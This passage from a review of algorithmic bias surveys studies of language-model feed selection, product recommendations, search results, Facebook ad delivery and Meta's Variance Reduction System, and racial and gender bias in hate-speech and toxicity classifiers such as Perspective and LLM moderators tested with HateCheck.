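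Topic and length mattered far more than who the author was. Topic alone explained 4.4% of the variation in which posts the models chose, and length 2.9%. No demographic characteristic explained more than about 0.4%. With a neutral instruction, the share of posts about news and social concerns was 27.6 points higher among chosen posts than among the others. This helps to explain the advantage of older authors, since such posts made up 48.7% of what people over 65 wrote but only 15.3% of what people aged 18 to 24 wrote. (The percentages of variation understate what a small group can lose, because a group with few members can't account for much of the total.)

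When the researchers compared posts with similar content, the typical demographic association across all groups shrank by about a third. The gap for Black authors remained statistically significant only for Claude. For the other two models, topic, length, tone and similar features may explain the gap, but with only 86 Black authors, the study could easily have missed a real remaining gap. The content measures did not include dialect, which could account for part of Claude's remaining gap, given how models respond to African American English.

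Likes and follower counts generally widened the gaps between groups. Even when the models saw only text, they chose posts whose authors had 57,000 followers on average, compared with 6,300 for the posts they passed over. The average for chosen posts rose to about 116,000 when the models could also see likes and reposts, although a few very popular accounts dominate these figures. The gap for Black authors, however, barely changed, and was 2.4 points after the researchers added both the platform data and the authors' stated identity.

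Stating identity added little for most other groups too. Pagan and colleagues conclude that hiding identity from a model does not make the outcome neutral. But they always added identity last, so the experiment does not show how a model would use identity if the text were its only other information. The models do not seem to have worked out each author's race first, though a model can still react to cues that it cannot or will not name. When the researchers asked Claude to guess race from a post, it correctly identified only 17% of the Black authors, and the other two models mostly refused to answer.

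The instructions changed the results considerably. When the models were told to choose posts that would provoke debate, men's share was 11.5 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rest. When they were told to choose popular posts, that difference nearly disappeared, but no instruction removed every gap.

This is the best evidence so far on how language models distribute attention among groups, but it comes from a simplified setting. Real feeds are personalised and change as users respond, the survey panel was older and more centrist than the platform's users, and all three models are now out of date.

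### Product suggestions by race and gender

Identity had much more effect in an experiment where the prompt included little else about the customer. Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to list ten products for customers described only by race and gender. They collected 15 lists for each of 15 groups and looked for words that appeared unusually often in one group's lists.

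The distinctive words in the lists for Black customers included "hair", "oil", "beard" and "lotion". For Asian customers they included "facial", "tea" and "rice", and for Middle Eastern customers "traditional" and "perfume". The lists for Latino customers had no distinctive words. White customers got headphones, smartwatches and reusable bottles, which suit almost anyone. As in the LAION photographs, the white person stands for people in general. The findings on gender are unusable because the paper's text and table contradict each other about women and men.

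The prompt encouraged stereotypes by requiring the model to explain why each product would suit that kind of person. Several words, including "rice", were barely statistically significant, and testing many words will produce a few significant results by chance. Some differences may be useful, since hair products differ by hair type. A customer's past purchases would be better information than race, and GPT-4o might rely on race much less if a shop provided them, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

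Xu and colleagues gave the model only the customer's identity, whereas Pagan and colleagues gave it the identity of each post's author along with the post itself. The YouTube audit did not state anyone's ethnicity, but language and viewing history were enough to produce unequal results. Removing race from the prompt would probably prevent most of the stereotyped shopping lists, but it would do little for Black authors on X or for children who want Kyrgyz cartoons.

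### Re-ranking as a remedy

Re-ranking changes the order of a model's finished list without changing the model. In the simplest version that worked well for Ekstrand and Kluver, the program repeatedly takes the highest-ranked remaining book that would not make the balance between male and female authors worse. On Goodreads, when the algorithms used only which books people had shelved, they lost between 1.7% and 7.1% of their accuracy this way. They lost at most 4.2% when the list was re-ranked to match the balance in each reader's own books.

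Ferraro and colleagues based their remedy on interviews with nine musicians, seven of them men. The musicians mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all wanted platforms to promote women, and some advised doing it gradually so that listeners would not object. The researchers therefore moved every male artist down by a fixed number of places, then simulated 20 rounds in which users listened to the top ten and the model learned from that listening. Moving men down seven places raised women's share of recommendations almost 2 points above their share of past listening and reduced accuracy by 4.9% on average. Moving men down 20 places added more than 6 points but reduced accuracy by 15%.

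Over time, the program had to move fewer artists, because the model learned from the new listening and began to recommend more women on its own. Feedback loops can therefore help to narrow a gap as well as widen it. But the simulated users accepted every recommendation. Real listeners might skip unfamiliar artists, and the model would then learn to recommend those artists less. Part of the loss of accuracy also comes from the test, which counts a recommendation as correct only if it matches what people had already chosen.

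Someone also has to decide what a fair share is. The target for books by women could be 22.7%, as in the Library of Congress; about 45%, as on Goodreads readers' shelves; or half. Using the Library of Congress figure preserves whatever inequality exists in publishing, while a target of half overrides some readers' preferences. Ekstrand and Kluver offer their methods without saying which target is right.

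Re-ranking by group also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Ekstrand and Kluver could establish the author's gender for only about 35% of Goodreads books, and their source listed no non-binary authors. A platform that does not know its authors' race cannot balance their exposure by race, even if it chose not to collect that data in order to avoid discrimination.

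## Search results and the delivery of advertisements

A search engine ranks pages much as a recommender ranks songs, but it responds to words the user types, so people tend to read its results as an answer. *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), by the information scientist Safiya Noble, made search a central case in the study of algorithmic bias. Search engines and social networks also determine who sees which advertisement. The evidence is much stronger for advertising than for search results, because anyone can buy advertisements and run experiments with them.

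### What Google returned for "black girls"

In 2011 Noble searched Google for "black girls" and found pornography on the first page, though the query did not mention sex. Her book also criticises how search results portray Latina and Asian women. She attributes such results to links, money and popularity.

Links were the basis of PageRank, Google's original ranking method. It gives page *p* the score

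R(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ_q R(q)/L(q)

The sum runs over all pages *q* that link to *p*, *L(q)* is the number of links on page *q*, *N* is the number of pages on the web, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. Each link works as a vote, and votes from high-scoring pages count for more. Noble argues that this favours whoever can afford to gather links. Pornography companies had the money and skill to tailor their sites to common search phrases and to buy advertising, and few organisations for Black girls could compete. Pages near the top then attract more visitors and more links, much as popular songs in a recommender become more popular.

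Noble sees these results as a version of the jezebel stereotype, which portrays Black women as always sexually available and which slaveholders used to excuse rape. In her view, Google's ranking repeated this stereotype, which had served white men for centuries, even if Google did not intend it to. The company sold advertising around the ranking and presented it as a neutral measure of relevance.

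Critics can point out that Noble's evidence consists largely of a small number of searches. Like the journalists' tests of Google's AI answers in August 2026, these searches show that a result occurred but not how common such results were. By the time her book came out, Google no longer returned mainly pornography for "black girls". In February 2018 the engineering association IEEE publicly criticised the book because a search suggested in its blurb did not give the predicted results. The IEEE historian behind the criticism later admitted that he had not read the book, and apologised. A search in 2018 can't refute a result from 2011, and the improvement supports Noble's view that Google could have acted earlier. But it also means that her examples can't be used to judge what Google shows now.

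A more serious objection is that Google was giving its users what they asked for, if most people who typed "black girls" wanted pornography. Noble reports that the company blamed such results on web publishers and users. She replies that ranking by popularity serves the majority at the expense of everyone else. A Black girl who searches for girls like herself gets results shaped by what other people want from her. Google also overrode popularity in other cases, by removing unlawful pages and letting advertisers pay to appear above the ranked results.

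Noble's reply succeeds as a moral argument, because a result can be harmful even when demand for it is high. Her explanation of the ranking is plausible but untested. She could not see Google's data, so she could not establish how much of the result came from links, marketing by pornography companies or users' clicks.

### Advertisements about arrest records

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney noticed that a search for her name brought up an advertisement falsely suggesting that she had been arrested. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records about people. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether such advertisements appeared more often in searches for names common among Black Americans.

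She took 63 first names, mostly from earlier studies of names given to Black and white babies, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. She collected 2,184 full names of real people with these first names. In autumn 2012 she searched for each full name on Google and on the Reuters website, where Google also supplied the advertisements.

On the Reuters site, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of Instant Checkmate's 488 advertisements for Black-identifying names and in 48% of its 638 advertisements for white-identifying names. These figures are approximate, because another passage in the paper gives a total about 9% lower for the "arrest" advertisements on Reuters. On Google itself, 92% of the advertisements for Black-identifying names and 80% of those for white-identifying names suggested an arrest. "Arrest" advertisements appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record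 for anyone with that name. Some names were exceptions to the racial pattern, including Dustin, a mostly white name that drew "arrest" advertisements at least 81% of the time.

On Google, Black-identifying and white-identifying names differed more in how often the company's advertisements appeared beside them than in how the advertisements were worded. Black-identifying names made up 38% of the names searched, but 366 of the 432 advertisements (85%) appeared beside them.

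Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, without regard to first names. If so, the difference in wording arose when Google chose between the texts. Users may have clicked on ads containing the word "arrest" more often when they appeared beside Black-identifying names, and Google's software may have responded by showing those ads with such names more often. Sweeney saw only the finished pages, so her experiment could not separate Google's role from the advertiser's.

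### How the auction works

Later researchers solved this problem by becoming advertisers themselves. Most of them chose Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, describe how an advertisement gets to a user there. The advertiser supplies a text and an image, chooses a target audience and an objective such as clicks, and sets a budget. Facebook then bids on the advertiser's behalf. Whenever it has space to show a user an advertisement, it holds an auction among all the advertisements whose target audience includes that user. The winner is the one with the highest total value, which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give as

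total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

Suppose an employer advertises a job to all adults and bids $10 per click. The system predicts a 2% chance that a certain man will click and a 1.2% chance that a certain woman will. Leaving quality aside, the advertisement is worth 20 cents in the man's auction and 12 cents in the woman's. If the best rival advertisement is worth 15 cents in both, the man sees the job and the woman does not. If all men and women were like these two, only men would see it, although women were 60% as likely to click. The auction would turn a partial difference in predicted clicks into a total difference in who sees the job, much as the image-labelling model exaggerated a difference when it labelled every cook a woman. Real predictions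 and rival advertisements vary from user to user, so the outcome is less extreme.

Women could also miss the advertisement for a reason unrelated to the job. If both users had a 2% chance of clicking, but a cosmetics company had made an offer worth 25 cents to show the woman its own advertisement, the employer would again reach only the man.

### Price or prediction?

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker proposed the second explanation after running advertisements for careers in science and technology. Ali and colleagues recount that more men than women saw the advertisements, although Facebook had more female users and women were more likely to click. A system that considered only the likelihood of a click would have favoured women. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that advertising to women costs more because more advertisers compete for their attention, so an advertiser who treats men and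 women alike reaches mostly men.

Ali and colleagues tested Lambrecht and Tucker's claim that the market can skew an audience by itself. They ran the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men with very low budgets and under 45% men with high budgets, which confirmed the claim. A small charity may therefore reach fewer women than a large company with the same advertisement.

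In many comparisons on Facebook, Ali and colleagues found that advertisements with the same budget and target audience, running at the same time, reached different people, which price cannot explain. Advertisements about bodybuilding went to audiences over 80% male, and some about cosmetics to audiences over 90% female. Advertisements about hip-hop reached audiences over 85% Black, and those about country music reached audiences over 80% white. To test whether users' reactions caused this, the researchers made the images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. The advertisements still went to different audiences depending on the hidden image. Facebook's software had apparently classified the images and predicted who would like them before anyone could respond.

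Measuring race took more work, because Facebook does not report it to advertisers. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter register, which includes race, to upload a list with white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. They then inferred viewers' race from Facebook's report of where people saw the advertisement. They also ran a version with the regions swapped. About a tenth of views came from elsewhere, so the researchers could not use them to infer race.

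The last experiments by Ali and colleagues concerned jobs and housing, where American law restricts discrimination. The US housing department had accused Facebook of enabling illegal discrimination, and Facebook had answered that the department had no evidence about its delivery system. The experiments provided such evidence by showing that advertisements with identical targeting reached different audiences. Advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while the audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Some housing advertisements reached an audience over 72% Black, while others reached one about 51% Black.

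These are the most extreme cases, and they come from the researchers' own advertisements, not from typical job or housing advertisements on Facebook. They still show that an employer who targets everyone can reach a segregated audience without knowing it.

### Similar jobs and similar colleges

Facebook could still defend the result for lumber jobs. American law lets employers prefer qualified people, and if more men on Facebook have worked in forestry, the software may have been showing the advertisements to qualified users. To rule this out, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised pairs of jobs that require similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. One pair was delivering pizzas for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and groceries for Instacart, where most are women. A system that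 selected only for qualifications would show both advertisements to similar audiences.

Imana and colleagues found that the audiences for job advertisements on Facebook differed by gender in a way that qualifications could not justify. They found no such skew on LinkedIn. This one test doesn't prove that LinkedIn is free of bias, but the contrast suggests that the skew on Facebook is not inevitable.

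The experiment does not show that Facebook's predictions were wrong. Women may click more often on the Instacart advertisement, perhaps because they know other women who work there. A practical problem with the argument that systems merely mirror society is that, even if the prediction is accurate on average, women who would have liked the Domino's job may never hear of it, and the next round of hiring then gives the software more data linking such jobs to men.

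Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, applied the same idea to race. At American for-profit colleges, 25% of students are Black, compared with 14% at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that, like them, admit many of their applicants and teach online. For example, they paired Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, with Colorado State University, where 7% are. The advertisements' headlines differed only in the college's name, and the images showed only a campus or a logo.

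The researchers ran each pair twice, swapping the regions the second time. In all six experiments, the for-profit college's advertisement reached a higher proportion of Black people, and the difference was statistically significant in five. When they used pictures of students from the colleges' real advertisements, the gap between Strayer and Colorado State grew from 7 to 11 percentage points, and the gap was significant for all three pairs. They also tested DeVry University, one of three institutions that had faced legal scrutiny over marketing or recruitment. The audience for its advertisement was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's.

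Showing Black users more advertisements for DeVry, a for-profit college, may harm them, because students at for-profit colleges default on their loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. Auditors who checked only for groups that miss out on advertisements would have counted the DeVry advertisements as a benefit to Black users.

Familiarity with a college's name could explain part of the gap. Imana and colleagues tried to limit this effect by choosing colleges with little prestige and advertising them outside their home states, but they could not eliminate it. They also measured only the difference between the two advertisements' audiences, because competition from other advertisers might have skewed both. If both audiences had been 60% Black, the researchers would have counted no bias.

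### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements and settled the case within a week. According to the department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. It also gave up a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

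The system compares the people who see a housing advertisement with those who could have seen it. For each group *g*, it computes *E_g*, the group's share of all the advertisements that the target audience saw in the previous 30 days, and *D_g*, the group's share of views of the advertisement in question. The "variance", which is not the statistical quantity of that name, is

variance = ½ × Σ_g |E_g − D_g|

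If men and women should each get half of the views but men get 40% and women 60%, the variance is 10%. The system then raises or lowers the bids to bring the shares closer together. Users state their own gender, but Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. St George's also classed people by surname, to mark them down. Meta needs a similar proxy to check whether its system treats people equally.

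The settlement requires only a set share of advertisements to meet the limit. Guidehouse, a consulting firm proposed and paid by Meta and approved by the Justice Department, checks the results. The table shows the May to August 2024 results for housing advertisements with more than 1,000 views, taken from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Limit on variance | Required share of advertisements | Share that met the limit |
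|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, as it had in the first review, which it announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). Guidehouse could confirm the arithmetic and test the method on artificial data, but because it worked from totals that Meta supplied, it had little means of checking who had seen the advertisements.

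Imana and colleagues (2025) argue that the targets are too lenient. The targets are based on views, not people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times is scored as having no gender disparity. They also give every advertisement equal weight. If Meta let the largest 19% of advertisements miss the 10% limit for race, about 79% of all views could go uncorrected, an estimate based on the sizes of some 33,000 political advertisements. There is no evidence that Meta does this, but meeting the targets would not rule it out.

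The researchers then tested the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, labelling one of each pair as housing to switch the system on. The advertisements were for other things, such as golf, a hair product and colleges, because running a real housing advertisement without the label would break Meta's rules. The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. The variance for gender was mostly within the limits even without the system.

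The size of this improvement is uncertain. Outsiders can't see the target shares, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the audience shares of advertisements that the system had corrected, which makes those advertisements look close to their targets. The change in the hair product's audience is harder to dispute. It was 60 to 65% Black without the system and about 43% with it.

Advertisements under Meta's corrective system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost the advertiser 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less, so the system made the audience more equal partly by shrinking it. Imana and colleagues found that splitting an advertisement's budget between groups reached more people in every group for less money. The lower reach and higher cost therefore came from Meta's design and were not an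 unavoidable result of making delivery fairer.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, where no targets apply. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as a job or credit offer, its audience was still 55 to 60% Black, close to the result with no label. The test used only one advertisement, repeated three times for each label, but it suggests that the system's effect depends mostly on the court-ordered targets. The Justice Department had accused Meta of discriminating by religion too, among other characteristics, but the system corrects only for gender and estimated race.

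In its January 2023 press release, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the U.S. Department of Justice said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Neither side seems to have announced what would happen after that date, so it is unclear whether Meta still has to meet the targets.

### Findings in the Netherlands and France

In Europe the main cases have concerned jobs. The campaign group Global Witness paid for Facebook ads for real vacancies, using gender-neutral words and pictures. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, describes the results in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview published by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı in October 2026. Facebook showed jobs for mechanics and electricians mostly to men, and jobs for teachers and hairdressers mostly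 to women. Tests in the Netherlands and France gave similar results, and campaigners complained to regulators in both countries.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated by sex and had neglected its duty of care to Dutch users. It did not find discrimination by age, although tests had shown differences between age groups. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to Bannor, the company acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses gender, age, location and interests to decide who sees which advertisement. At the end of 2025, France's equality body, the Defender of Rights, also found that Meta's system discriminated unlawfully and gave the company three months to correct it.

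Bannor, whose organisation brought the Dutch complaint, calls that ruling the first to hold a large technology company to account under a European country's equal treatment law. Neither body can force Meta to comply as a court could, and it is unclear whether the company has changed its system in response. Both bodies still rejected the defence that the software merely shows people what they are likely to click on. The American settlement sets numerical limits for housing advertisements but leaves job advertisements to Meta's discretion. The European bodies treated the skew in job advertisements as unlawful but did not set a limit.

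Bannor suspects that ethnic origin and religion also affect who sees a vacancy, but her organisation's evidence covers only gender and age. Meta reports to advertisers how many men and women saw an advertisement, how old they were and where they live. American researchers used a public list of voters to make up for the lack of data on race, but that list does not record religion.

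## Classifiers that detect hate speech and toxicity

Platforms control what people see by removing posts as well as by recommending them. There are too many posts for human moderators to read, so platforms use programs called classifiers to score text for hate speech or "toxicity", a broader term that includes rudeness. A classifier can harm a group by flagging its members' acceptable posts or by missing abuse directed at them.

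### From a sample of posts to a decision

To build a classifier, a developer first collects posts. A random sample would contain few abusive ones, because abuse is rare. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. Developers therefore often search for posts that contain slurs and insults. Annotators, usually crowdworkers who see only the text, then label each post. The classifier learns from these labels which words and phrases predict abuse, and it gives each new post a score, typically between 0 and 1. The platform picks a threshold and removes, hides or reviews the posts that score above it.

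Because abuse is rare, a fairly accurate classifier can still be wrong about most of the posts it removes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are abusive, and the classifier removes 80 of them along with 4% of the other 9,900. That is 396 acceptable posts, or about five for every abusive post removed. Differences in false-positive rates between groups also add up over many posts. If two groups each write 10,000 acceptable posts, rates of 4% and 8% mean that one group loses 400 posts and the other 800.

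Much of the older evidence concerns Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and the New York Times and other publishers built it into their comment systems.

### Identity terms as signals of abuse

Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Jigsaw's own researchers, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in a test sample from the same source were toxic, so by Bayes' rule

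P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

More than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about 6% of those containing "heterosexual". With few harmless examples to learn from, a classifier can reduce its errors by treating the word "gay" itself as evidence of abuse. The data accurately recorded how people insulted each other on Wikipedia, but the classifier applied the same association to gay people describing themselves.

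Swapping one identity term for another in a sentence easily exposes bias in a toxicity classifier. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of classifiers that rate "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic.

Dixon and colleagues tried to fix their classifier by retraining it with more harmless text. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words, enough to bring each word's share of toxic examples into line with the rest of the data. To test the new model, they inserted 50 identity terms into templates such as "I hate all …" and "… people are just like everyone else". The differences between the terms' false-positive rates shrank by 29%, and performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages did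 not help. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that a later version of Perspective, which Jigsaw had built to reduce this bias, still showed some of it.

The harm such a bias does depends on how a website uses the scores. If the site deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people will find it harder to discuss gay life there. But Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" will appear on the site sooner than others.

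### African American English

Adding harmless examples works only for words that someone has thought to list. A dialect differs from standard English in many words and constructions, few of which name a group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. The two sentences mean the same in African American English, and its speakers don't consider either toxic.

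Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets. Thomas Davidson and others published the first, of about 25,000 tweets, in 2017, and Antigoni Founta and others published the second, of about 100,000, in 2018. The classifier trained on Davidson's data wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white speakers. The one trained on Founta's data wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% of such tweets, respectively, as abusive. It also wrongly labelled as harmless 30.5% of the tweets in white-associated English that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English.

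A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have mistakenly thought that the classifier trained on Davidson's data worked better for speakers of African American English. It matched the annotators' labels for 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of those in white-associated English. The first figure was higher because annotators had labelled most of the tweets in African American English offensive, and the classifier usually did the same.

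Davidson's tweets were collected by searching for words in a hate speech lexicon, so the rate of 46.3% does not apply to everyday tweets. The rate may also be too low, because when annotators mistook a harmless tweet for an offensive one, the test counted the classifier as correct if it agreed with them.

Davidson and colleagues tested classifiers on more ordinary tweets, from accounts that mostly used one dialect or the other. They trained one classifier on each of five datasets, including the one Davidson had helped build. The table shows the share of tweets each classifier flagged.

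| Training data and annotators | Label | African American English | White-associated English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, labelled by the researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem, labelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson, labelled by crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson, labelled by crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck, labelled by the researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
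| Founta, labelled by crowdworkers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta, labelled by crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The classifier trained on Davidson's own dataset had the largest relative gaps. Racism was the only label applied more often to tweets in white-associated English. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data applied it to 0.3% of those tweets and 0.1% of tweets in African American English.

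These rates show how often the classifiers flagged tweets, but not how often they were wrong, because nobody had checked whether the tweets were abusive. Speakers of the two dialects might differ in how often they use offensive words. The variant of the N-word that ends in "-a", which Black Americans typically use without hostility, appeared in 2.25% of the tweets in African American English and 0.15% of the others. "Bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5% respectively. The classifier trained on Davidson's data labelled nearly every tweet with either word as hateful or offensive. But the two words can explain at most about 3 points of the 14-percentage-point gap between its total rates for the two dialects (22% and 8%). Other swear words may account for more of the gap, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that the classifiers also learned to treat harmless features of African American English as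 signs of abuse. That would fit Hofmann and colleagues' later findings on how language models judge speakers of the dialect.

### What annotators know and believe

Sap and colleagues suspected that annotators misjudged tweets because they didn't recognise the dialect. They took 1,351 tweets from the two collections and asked crowdworkers whether each could offend anyone. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its probable dialect, and others saw the author's probable race. Workers who saw only the text answered "yes" for tweets in African American English 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for those told the probable dialect and 30.1% for those told the probable race. Workers were less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally. They did so 26.9% of the time when they saw only the text and 18.0% when they were told the probable race, but knowing the dialect made no clear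 difference to these answers.

The experiment probably overstates how much the information alone would help. The instructions explained that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, which gave workers part of the answer. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so it is unknown how much the labels would have reduced its errors.

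Annotators' beliefs, as well as their ignorance of the dialect, help explain biased ratings. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) describes two online studies in which participants who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If many of a dataset's annotators rate posts this way, a classifier trained on it will learn both errors, removing more posts by Black users and fewer posts that attack Black people.

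Choosing annotators for their views does not reliably remove bias. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled one of the datasets that Davidson and colleagues tested, yet the classifier trained on it still flagged African American English as sexist almost twice as often. Nearly half of the crowdworkers who labelled data for Founta and colleagues lived in Venezuela, and the researchers did not examine whether this affected how the workers judged American slang.

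### The end of Perspective

Outsiders cannot tell how much annotators contributed to Perspective's bias, because Jigsaw did not document who they were. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service, also criticise Jigsaw for retraining the model without recording the versions. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number it rated as toxic fell by 49%. Audits from 2018 or 2019 therefore describe models that no longer exist. The bias also varied by language, with an abusive Hindi word scoring 0.10 and the same insult in English scoring 0.97.

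Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will run until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have published the service's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can reanalyse those scores, but they won't be able to run new swap tests after the service closes.

Perspective's effects will outlast the service, because AI developers used it to remove toxic text from training data and to evaluate the resulting language models. If Perspective flagged harmless text in African American English, the filter removed that text, and the evaluation could not reveal the loss because it used the same classifier. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

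### Language models as moderators

Jigsaw said in its announcement that demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen because AI has become more capable. Language models can read a platform's rules and explain a decision, which older classifiers could not do, but they are still too slow and expensive to check every post on a large platform. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which a small classifier checks most posts and a language model checks the ambiguous ones. Language models also label training data and summarise cases for human reviewers. The survey cites research in which some older models missed too much abuse, while others, which had safety training, flagged too much.

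*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests for such weaknesses with specially written sentences instead of collected posts. Its 29 tests are based on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. Each covers one skill, such as recognising a threat, a misspelled slur, or a post that quotes hate speech in order to condemn it. Many of the 3,728 sentences, all in English, come from templates that name different groups, so the set also works as a swap test. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. It therefore can't measure errors on reclaimed slurs, which are among the best documented in English.

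Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used HateCheck in September 2026 to test four language models from Chinese companies. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences they caught and the share of harmless ones they passed. Wang and Song then looked at the 421 templates that HateCheck fills in identically for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each group they computed

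excess error = average over templates of (error for the group − mean error for the other six groups)

Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed about 9% of hateful sentences about women and about 1% of the same sentences about the other groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash showed no clear gap. Röttger and colleagues had found a similar weakness in much simpler classifiers, which misjudged sentences about women about twice as often as those about other groups.

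The models also had to give reasons for their answers. Hy4 called "I have so much disdain for these women" a personal dislike, but called the same sentence hate speech when "trans people" replaced "women". Its reasons differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates in which it failed to flag a sentence about women. Stated reasons may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but a human reviewer would see them and might accept them.

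Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women shrank only slightly, possibly by chance. It doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess error for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's explanation was that immigrants were not on the list.

Some of the missed sentences may be excusable, because the same template can mean different things when it names different groups. People say "that woman" without thinking about gender, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to it, so a threat against "that woman" may well be personal rather than an attack on women. This hardly excuses Hy4 for also missing "Women are just so sickening". The models also did not generally exempt personal abuse. All four misclassified the same 26 sentences, and 24 of these were insults or threats,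 such as "You are human garbage", that the models called hate speech although they attacked no protected group.

Most of the difference in false positives between groups came from the make-up of the test. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. However, HateCheck contains reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and these accounted for 8 of the model's 13 errors about Black people. In the templates shared across groups, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points and came from at most five sentences. The errors still matter, because a Black user who writes a reclaimed slur would lose the post.

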